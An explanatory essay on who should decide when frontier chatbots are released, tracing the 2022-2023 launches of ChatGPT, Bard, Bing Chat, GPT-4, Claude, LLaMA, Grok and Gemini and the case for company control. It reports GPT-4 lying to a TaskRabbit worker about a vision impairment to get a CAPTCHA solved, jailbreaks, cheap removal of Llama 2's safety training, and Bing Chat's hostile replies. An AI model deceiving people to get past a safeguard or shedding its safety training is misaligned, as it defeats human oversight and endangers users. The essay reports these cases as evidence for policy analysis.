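# Who should decide when a frontier AI chatbot is released: companies or the public?

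## What releasing a chatbot involves, and who could decide it in 2023

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions and requests people type. It runs on a general-purpose AI model, a very large mathematical function that developers have fitted to enormous quantities of text. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within four months Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta had brought out chatbots or models of their own. Outside China, no public body had to approve any of them. The companies chose when to release their models, meaning when to let people outside the company use them, and people have argued ever since about whether companies should make that choice.

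### From text to product

In 2023, building a chatbot began with pre-training. The developer collected a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, and had the model repeatedly guess the next word. After wrong guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, to make the right word more likely. Any grammar or chemistry the model learned came from these adjustments, not from rules or facts that someone wrote into it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so few ever have to decide about releasing a frontier chatbot.

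Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, since many web pages list questions one after another. OpenAI used human ratings to turn base models into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. First, the researchers hired 40 contractors, who helped write good answers to about 13,000 requests, and trained the model to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked competing answers to some 33,000 requests, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the first model answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred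 a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT in nearly the same way, except that its trainers also wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this method fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than to any broader idea of human values. A company has therefore settled much of what its chatbot will and will not say before anyone considers releasing it.

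Developers then had people try to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. For GPT-4, which launched in March 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that an early version would explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, while the launch version refused. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that early versions were ineffective at doing so. After further training, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's own measurements.

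That figure warrants some caution because OpenAI chose the test prompts. OpenAI also conceded that users could still get round the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat them. The Alignment Research Center never had access to the version released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they thought to look for.

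After testing a model, developers build a product around it by adding a chat window, filters that block certain requests and answers, and often web search. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Microsoft listed what it had added to GPT-4 in Bing Chat: standing instructions that steer the model, links to source websites, classifiers that stop flagged text, and a cap on the number of exchanges in one session, because long conversations drifted. OpenAI used software and human reviewers to spot people who broke its rules, and warned, suspended or banned them. All of this ran on servers that the companies or their partners controlled, and most of what a company can undo after a release depends on that control.

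### The decisions inside a release

A company makes several decisions when it releases a chatbot, the most obvious being when to launch. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision. Forecasters recruited by the company predicted that delaying the launch another six months would lower the risk of developers racing one another, but OpenAI launched in March 2023.

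The company also decides who gets access. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free to the public as a "research preview", while Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group first and widened access as problems surfaced. Someone must also decide how strict the safeguards should be, and the strictest setting is not always best. An early version of GPT-4, for example, refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and OpenAI retrained it to answer. Whoever sets the filter has to choose among ideas of acceptable content, which vary with religion, culture and personal belief, as Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

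Releasing a chatbot also involves deciding what to disclose about it. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, an account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It withheld the model's size, its hardware, the make-up of its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could read about the dangers OpenAI had looked for, but they could not rebuild the model or repeat most of the tests run on its earlier versions.

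The remaining decision is whether to release the model's weights. Anyone who has them can alter the model and run it without the company, though a downloadable model may be of little use to someone without the hardware. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes a general distinction between release, which determines whether a component is available and to whom, and access, which also depends on the resources and skill people need to use it.

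### What a company can take back

Solaiman described a gradient of six levels of release, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components, including training data, can all be downloaded by anyone. Five arrangements cover most of this range for chatbots.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the developer can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Nearly everything, so long as nobody leaks or steals the weights |
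| Limited preview | Invited testers or people on a waiting list | It can end the preview or change the model, but cannot control what testers pass on |
| Paid interface | Businesses and programmers who send requests to the developer's servers | It can cap use, close accounts or swap the model, at a cost to customers who have built on it |
| Public chat | Anyone who may open an account | It can add safeguards or shut the service, but cannot recall answers already given |
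| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing in the copies already taken; it can only publish a newer version and hope that people switch |

Unlike the other forms of release, publishing downloadable weights has no "undo" function, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The filters and account bans described above run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but a user can train it further to remove them or to strengthen abilities that the developer never tested. If the developer later fixes a flaw, it cannot make anyone install the fix, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason not to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes safeguards on released weights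 as relatively easy to remove.

The permanence of releasing a model's weights magnifies the benefits as well as the harms. A researcher or small firm that has the weights can study and adapt the model, and the developer cannot later cut off their access. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper signed by people from AI companies, universities and civil society, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called that judgment tentative because methods for measuring a release's overall effects were still poor, and they expected some future models to need more restriction.

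Developers also have less control than it seems over a hosted model, one that stays on their own servers. Stability AI, a British company, planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after it first let people use the hosted version. Even without a leak, another developer can train a smaller model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation that Bengio and colleagues describe as greatly improving the efficiency of some later training. Rivals also react to a launch. OpenAI concluded in its own study of GPT-4 that the model's international impact would most likely come through demand for competing products in other countries, and switching GPT-4 off could not have ended that demand. A company can still stop its own hosted service, but whether it notices in time that it should depends on how closely it watches.

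### Who had a say in 2023

According to Bateman and colleagues, a fairly small number of for-profit companies, most of them Western, had made these choices among themselves and largely in private, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms. Solaiman observed in February 2023 that the field had no overarching standard for a responsible release and no organisation tasked with creating one.

Inside the companies, executives decided whether to release a chatbot. At Microsoft, a Responsible AI Council co-chaired by the company's president and chief technology officer considered the hard cases. At OpenAI, a December 2023 plan allowed the board of directors to reverse executives' decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

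OpenAI's unusual board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company, and it could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned to the job that same month, which suggests that the board had less power in practice than on paper.

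Microsoft had a formal role in deciding some OpenAI releases through its partnership with the company, not through its shareholding. It held 49% of the profit-making company but had no voting seat on the board. The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* reports that it got a non-voting observer after Altman's return. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's cloud computers, and Microsoft was the only outside company to which OpenAI gave the weights of its most powerful models. The two firms also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to OpenAI (2023), in a statement for the same UK summit, this board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, and GPT-4 was the first model to qualify.

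Outside testers and users could inform a release decision but had no vote in it. The experts who probed GPT-4 sent their findings to OpenAI, which chose what to do about them. Users could report bad answers from ChatGPT only after its release, and some could win up to $500 in credits for doing so.

### The law in early 2023

In 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union required approval before a chatbot's release, the way both do for new medicines. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in 2021, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024. Microsoft noted that it and OpenAI had set up their joint review process in 2021, well before any regulation required one.

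General laws applied to chatbots. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. In Europe, privacy law put duties on a company before launch, such as having a lawful ground for using people's data, though regulators normally checked compliance only after release. People could sue if they believed that a chatbot had injured them or that its maker had unlawfully copied their work. Bateman and colleagues judged that privacy and consumer law, and the prospect of lawsuits and future regulation, had some effect on release decisions.

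Existing law applied to the companies, but mostly after release, and how far it applied was uncertain. Nobody had settled who should be held responsible for harm that a user did with someone else's model. A regulator can order a company to change or close a hosted chatbot after release, but such an order does little about model weights that thousands of strangers have already copied.

### Five answers to the question

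Views on who should decide on a release fall into roughly five groups. Some would leave the decision with the developer, because it knows its model best and can correct a hosted product as it learns from users. Others want a public authority to approve each frontier release. A more moderate proposal would let companies keep deciding but legally require them to disclose their tests and submit to outside audits. Those who distrust concentrated power in companies or governments want to spread control of the technology more widely, in some versions by releasing the weights. Some would halt the development of more capable models until the public has agreed to it.

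## How competing companies built and released the chatbots of 2022 and 2023

Between November 2022 and December 2023, six American companies released the chatbots and models that started the dispute. Supporters of all five answers base their arguments on these releases. The companies differed widely in how long they tested, who got access first and what they told outsiders.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that searched the internet and wrote answers. Four people who worked on ChatGPT told The Verge that they liked WebGPT's conversational format and put a similar chat window on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022 (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, 2024).

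By the autumn, OpenAI's team had a prototype but disagreed about what to do with it. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Others preferred to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished, since Meta had just taken down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after it produced false research. Altman and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for launching a general chatbot early. Two researchers on the team, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, recalled that Schulman had the deciding vote and made the final decision about two weeks before the end of November. But Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, said on OpenAI's podcast that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to go ahead.

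The team had shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, roughly a tenth of whom used it every day. Kim said that most of the system existed by mid-November but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team gave up its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the last two weeks before release on red teaming. That was a short time, but OpenAI also had earlier experience to draw on. It had sold programmers access to earlier models for more than two years, and it credited lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, with shaping ChatGPT's safeguards.

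OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November so quietly that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to an article that Willison (2023) excerpted. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recounts that the company had told staff not to describe it as a product launch.

In its launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers and acknowledged that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior." The post did not include the model's size, any safety test results or how long the system had been tested. OpenAI released ChatGPT without a system card, though it later published one for GPT-4.

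In an internal poll, most employees had guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It passed a million within five days. The commonly quoted figure of 100 million users by January 2023 is less certain. Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*, attributed it to "some estimates", and it comes from analysts at the bank UBS, who used web-traffic data. The Verge put the count at more than 30 million after two months. Even that figure is hundreds of times what most employees had expected when they chose how much to test.

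Demand crashed ChatGPT's site within hours of launch. Within weeks, OpenAI was issuing updates based on users' complaints, such as that the answers were too long. Critics found factual errors and bias in the answers, and many schools banned ChatGPT over cheating. In March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's privacy regulator mentioned the breach when it acted against ChatGPT at the end of that month.

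### Google and Bard

Google had unveiled a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not turned it into a consumer product. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of building it into search. Bloomberg's article, *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

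In December 2022, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that the company reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment".

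Google scored its products on several measures of readiness before release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at the company, told the group responsible for upholding its AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need a perfect score in some areas, such as child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for a launch.

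Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and gave it first to "trusted testers" it had picked. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), explained in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard would run on a lightweight version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and so could serve more people. He did not say how large that version was.

Two days later, reporters noticed an error in Google's advertisement for Bard. The chatbot said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of planets outside the solar system, but The Conversation pointed out that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day. According to Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023), a company event that disappointed investors also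 contributed to the fall. Because the advertisement was prepared in advance, Google could have checked the answer before publishing it.

Pichai then asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, as Torres reported in *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo* (2023). He also wanted them to rewrite its bad answers. In a later memo, which CNBC (2023) printed in full, Pichai said that 80,000 employees and 10,000 invited testers had helped test Bard.

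Those large numbers don't show what the testers found or how Google responded. Bloomberg learned of some of the findings. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving answers would probably result in serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a note asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it.

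In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In the statement Bloomberg printed, she did not deny that her reviewers had advised against the launch.

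Google opened Bard on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list, but would not say how many it would admit (Fortune, 2023). "Things will go wrong," Pichai told staff that day. A security researcher soon got Bard to say that it sided with the US government in the antitrust case against Google and hoped a court would break up the company's monopoly. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports this episode and Google's reply that Bard should not endorse a viewpoint on subjective topics.

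Some Google employees disagreed with the reviewers. They thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because Google did not publish the risk evaluation.

### Bing Chat

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard, but had been preparing for months. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the company's first tests of GPT-4 to late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI staff tried to get harmful answers from a version of the model with no added safeguards. A team of experts then tried many times to defeat the safeguards of Bing itself.

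Microsoft also built a way to test many conversations at once. Its specialists wrote templates for conversations that could lead to harmful content, and a program played the user in those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, following guidelines that the specialists refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content, and repeated the measurement each time the product changed.

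Bing Chat gave strange and incorrect replies within days of reaching users. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the stranger ones, includes a reply to a reporter from The Verge who had asked for gossip about Microsoft, in which the chatbot told a story about secretly controlling its developers' webcams. When a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, the chatbot declared its love and wrote, "You're married, but you love me." It insulted other users. People also reported more ordinary failures to Fortune (2023), such as wrong answers about the current year and errors in financial calculations.

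Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after a week of public testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. The model also tended to match the user's tone, so hostile or intimate messages drew similar replies. Microsoft admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using a search tool for general discovery and social entertainment. It also reported that users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up.

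This partly explains how months of testing could miss something users found in a week. The measures Microsoft named covered jailbreaks, harmful content and statements unsupported by the search results. Checking for those problems would not necessarily reveal that a two-hour conversation could turn strange, and some early users did talk to Bing for that long.

To address the problem, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day, as it announced in a follow-up post also titled *The new Bing & Edge*. Most people found their answers within five exchanges, so the limit affected ordinary searchers little. Over the following weeks, Microsoft raised the limits to ten exchanges a conversation and 120 a day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. Because the preview had a waiting list, fewer people encountered the problem than would have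 in an open launch, although the preview already reached 169 countries.

When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, it described the underlying model only as a new and more powerful one from OpenAI. It confirmed on 14 March that the model was GPT-4. Members of the public had therefore been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the model's risks.

### GPT-4

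That same day, OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, through a waiting list, to programmers. Most of the testing described above had used earlier versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the company's internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, four days before release, though the company had also tested several similar versions.

Some outside testers tried GPT-4 with tools. One connected it to a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules, a catalogue of chemicals for sale and a program that plans chemical synthesis. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 and these tools found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at a home address even though the supplier had asked for a laboratory address. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or knew that the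 buyer worked at a university. The leukaemia drug was a harmless starting point, but OpenAI acknowledged that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds.

In a well-known test by the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

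This exchange is limited evidence about GPT-4's behaviour, because the testers had set it the task and prompted it to reason out loud. OpenAI was also cautious about the centre's reassuring overall result, because the testers could not train the model further for the task, and the released version had a longer memory for text and solved problems better than the versions they had tested. OpenAI wrote that "a reliable judgement" would require the testers to examine the final version, with training of their own, but it released GPT-4 before they had done so.

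OpenAI had also designed and tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. The system card did not cover the model's ability to interpret images, which OpenAI held back from general release until September 2023 and then described in a separate card. By the company's own measurements, the safeguards did help. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw abusive text, GPT-4 gave toxic answers 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

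OpenAI was much less open about how it had built GPT-4. Besides the details mentioned earlier, such as size and hardware, it withheld everything about the model's architecture except its general type, and everything about the training method except the two familiar stages. It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

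The missing details made OpenAI's results harder to judge. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. A model may do well on an exam because the questions were in its training data. OpenAI checked for this and found that a minority of them were in GPT-4's. It ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. That procedure is sensible, but nobody outside the company could repeat it without the training data. OpenAI also chose to disclose that it had accidentally mixed parts of one well-known set of test problems into that data, and it left that set out of its results.

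### Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released its chatbot Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Six days earlier, the company had written in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

Anthropic held Claude back because it did not want to speed up the development of more capable AI. For the same reason, it generally avoided publishing work on how to make models stronger and was careful about publicly demonstrating what they could do. Its decision to release Claude depended partly on what competitors had already released. It began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. By then the public could already use ChatGPT and Bing Chat, so withholding Claude would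 have done less to keep such abilities out of circulation.

Claude is the clearest case in this period of a company withholding a finished chatbot from the public for safety reasons. However, the evidence is the company's own account, and outsiders could not have known in 2022 what the company was withholding.

Anthropic first released Claude to businesses. A few partners, including the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, had tried it for some months in a closed test. From 14 March, other companies could request access. Anthropic did not disclose the first version's size or publish a system card for it, but said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' abilities and safety. In July it opened a successor, Claude 2, to the public in the United States and Britain, and published a document describing its tests.

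### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta distributed its models' weights instead of running a chatbot on its own servers. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and company laboratories could apply for a copy, and Meta decided case by case whether to grant access. The licence did not allow commercial use.

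Meta disclosed far more about LLaMA than OpenAI would about GPT-4 three weeks later. It published each model's size, the sources of the training text and the share from each, and the hardware used. Training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 specialised chips. Meta also reported LLaMA's results on standard tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness. It had not trained the models to refuse harmful requests, because they were meant for research rather than consumer use.

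The restriction on who could have LLaMA lasted about a week. In early March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people passed copies around through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Meta had some copies removed from public websites. It said it would keep giving the models to approved researchers, and defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness.

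Outsiders quickly made LLaMA more useful. One programmer wrote software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The group spent less than $600 to train it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. It soon closed its public demonstration, citing the cost and the weakness of its content filters, but people who already had LLaMA could still repeat the training from the group's published code.

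In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before distributing LLaMA. Meta dropped the application process for its next model, Llama 2, which it released on 18 July in sizes up to 70 billion weights, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Nearly anyone could download the model and use it commercially. Users had to accept a licence that listed forbidden uses and barred them from using the model to improve other companies' language models. Any firm whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, objected to Meta describing such a licence as open source.

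This time Meta also released chat versions with safety training. It had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation, try to provoke harmful answers. Meta released the chat model with 70 billion weights on schedule but held back the smaller 34-billion version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. That was an unusually specific case of a developer delaying a release over unfinished tests.

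Meta disclosed less about the training data than it had in February, although more people could now run the model. It described the text as a new mix from publicly available sources that excluded Meta's own user data, but did not list the sources.

In October researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that they had undone the safety training in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's model for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. Meta's licence forbade many of the uses this would allow, but Meta would have had to find and sue the people who broke the terms to enforce it.

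### Grok and Gemini

In early November 2023, xAI, which Elon Musk had founded earlier that year, announced Grok and offered it to a limited number of people in the United States. The company called Grok a very early product, the best it could do with two months of training. It also advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected, which suggests that it expected some customers to dislike strict filters.

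xAI published scores on mathematics and coding tests, and a short description of the model with one line on safety checks: early testers had tried it out, including with adversarial prompts. It did not report what they found. In December it opened Grok to subscribers who paid for the most expensive plan on X, Musk's social network. Users soon noticed that Grok sometimes refused a request by citing OpenAI's rules. An xAI engineer explained that the web text used in training contained many answers from ChatGPT, and that the company had picked some up by accident. A year after ChatGPT's launch, its output was already part of the material from which competitors built their models.

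Google announced Gemini, the successor to its earlier models, in three sizes on 6 December. It added the middle one, Gemini Pro, to Bard the same day in more than 170 countries. Only selected customers, developers and safety experts could use the largest, Gemini Ultra, while Google finished its checks, which included red teaming by outsiders. Google released Ultra to paying subscribers in February 2024.

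Google promoted Ultra while holding it back from release. Two months before the public could try the model, Google published results in which Ultra beat GPT-4 on most of the tests the company had chosen. It also released a video in which Gemini seemed to hold a fluent spoken conversation about objects on a table. Google later confirmed that it had used still images and written prompts, and had edited the result. The company gave the sizes of the smallest Gemini models, which run on phones, but not those of Pro or Ultra, and said little about the training data.

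### The launches side by side

The table below lists the releases in order. The testing periods are hard to compare because the companies measured them from different starting points. OpenAI counted its work on GPT-4 from the end of training, while Google's six weeks for Bard run from the day it admitted outside testers. The two-week figure for ChatGPT comes from interviews given long afterwards. For LLaMA, Llama 2, Grok and Gemini, the developers described some tests without saying how long they took. A short or missing period may therefore reflect poor disclosure as much as hurried testing.

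| Release | Date | Form of release | Known testing beforehand | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Free public chat | Trial with about 50 friends and relatives; two weeks with much red teaming | Size, training data, safety test results |
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | Public chat with a waiting list | Model tests from late summer 2022, then numerous rounds on the product | That the model was GPT-4, until 14 March |
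| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers; leaked in early March | Standard tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness; no period given | Little: Meta published sizes, data sources and hardware |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Paid chat; paid interface with a waiting list | About seven months from the end of training | Size, hardware, computing power, data, details of method |
| Claude | 14 March 2023 | Interface for businesses, on request | In-house research from spring 2022; some months with partners | Size, training data, safety test results |
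| Bard | 21 March 2023 | Public chat with a waiting list, US and UK | About six weeks with outside testers, plus 80,000 staff | Size, internal risk evaluation |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Downloadable weights under a licence | Red teaming by more than 350 people; no period given | Sources of the training data |
| Grok | Early November 2023 | Limited US preview, then paid subscribers | Adversarial testing by early users; no period given | Size, training data, safety test results |
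| Gemini Pro | 6 December 2023 | Public chat, through Bard | Internal safety tests; no period given | Size, details of the training data |

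## The view that the developer should decide

AI companies decide when and on what terms to release their chatbots, and many people in the industry, and some outside it, think they should keep that power. They argue that a developer knows its model best, can act as quickly as the technology changes, and faces lawsuits and a damaged reputation if it makes mistakes. Some also believe that companies learn things from gradual releases that no laboratory test would show.

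### Knowledge, speed and the price of mistakes

A developer can test a model throughout training, remove its safeguards to see what it could do, and monitor activity inside the network. Outsiders can rarely do any of this without the developer's help. In July 2026 The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* acknowledged that governments had some expertise in evaluating models, but said that "the private sector has more."

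Speed matters because a rule can go out of date before it takes effect. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says that developers update their models almost weekly. Lawmakers had tried to identify frontier models by features such as the computing power used in training. Developers then found that further training a model to reason through problems could improve it greatly, and many of the legal definitions would not have covered the resulting models. Ball also doubts that a government agency would get the money and technology it needed. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties but was short of funds and relied on outdated computer systems.

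Mistakes can be expensive. Alphabet's market value fell after Bard made an error about a telescope. Ball expects AI companies to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. He also thinks tort law, under which people can sue over harm, almost certainly applies to developers in at least some cases.

But investors can only punish problems they know about. They reacted to a factual error in an advertisement, but did not know that an internal evaluation a month later advised Google not to launch Bard. Lawsuits have a different limit, since a company cannot pay more than it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could compensate the victims of such a disaster, so the threat of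 being sued gives them too little reason to prevent one.

### Learning from gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for gradual release. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and it wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and correcting course after each, in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration." OpenAI argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Gradual release would also give the public and lawmakers time to adapt while the stakes were still fairly low.

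Bing Chat is good evidence for the argument that developers learn from release. Within a week, users discovered that long conversations went wrong, a problem that months of testing had missed, and Microsoft quickly limited how long conversations could be. It could do this because it ran the model on its own servers and the harm was mostly embarrassment. Meta could not impose a similar limit once LLaMA's weights leaked. Learning from release also means that users encounter the faults first, as ChatGPT subscribers did when a bug exposed their payment details.

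OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and said that it would then change its plans significantly. In 2019 it had withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It later called this "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, disagreed and argued that the company was already following the gradual approach because it had released GPT-2 in stages. Both sides favour gradual release, but they disagree about how careful a company should be before it has evidence of harm. If the harm is a biological weapon, it is not safe to rely on users to supply that evidence.

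### The case against prior approval

Some defenders of company control mainly argue against government approval. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much as drugs are. Daniel Castro replied for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He accepted that the newest models posed real cybersecurity risks but thought government approval was the wrong remedy.

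Castro first objects that requiring approval would delay releases. Companies often develop a new model in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. He also expects that once companies need permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones." Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Castro pointed out that officials with a veto could have held up all the company's new models. Finally, an American approval requirement would not bind foreign developers, and anyone could still download the open-weight models they published.

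Castro also rejects the comparison with medicines. He sees a model as an information product, closer to software or speech than to a drug, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. He would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, so that it could work with companies without controlling their releases. He also wants the country to fix its insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before AI made it easier.

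Approval can be slow, as the aircraft comparison shows, but a body set up to review software need not take years. The point about foreign models is stronger. The Economist put China's best models only months behind America's, and most of them were open-weight. It estimated that Chinese developers might need up to a year to match the strongest American systems, partly because American companies were making it harder to train on their models' answers. A delay of that length could still be useful if software makers used it to fix flaws. Foreign competition also makes a company's own decision to hold a model back less effective, since a rival may release something similar anyway.

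### How a safety framework works

Developers who want to keep the decision have written rules for making it. In these rules, called safety frameworks, a company promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, it will not go further without certain safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, known as AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

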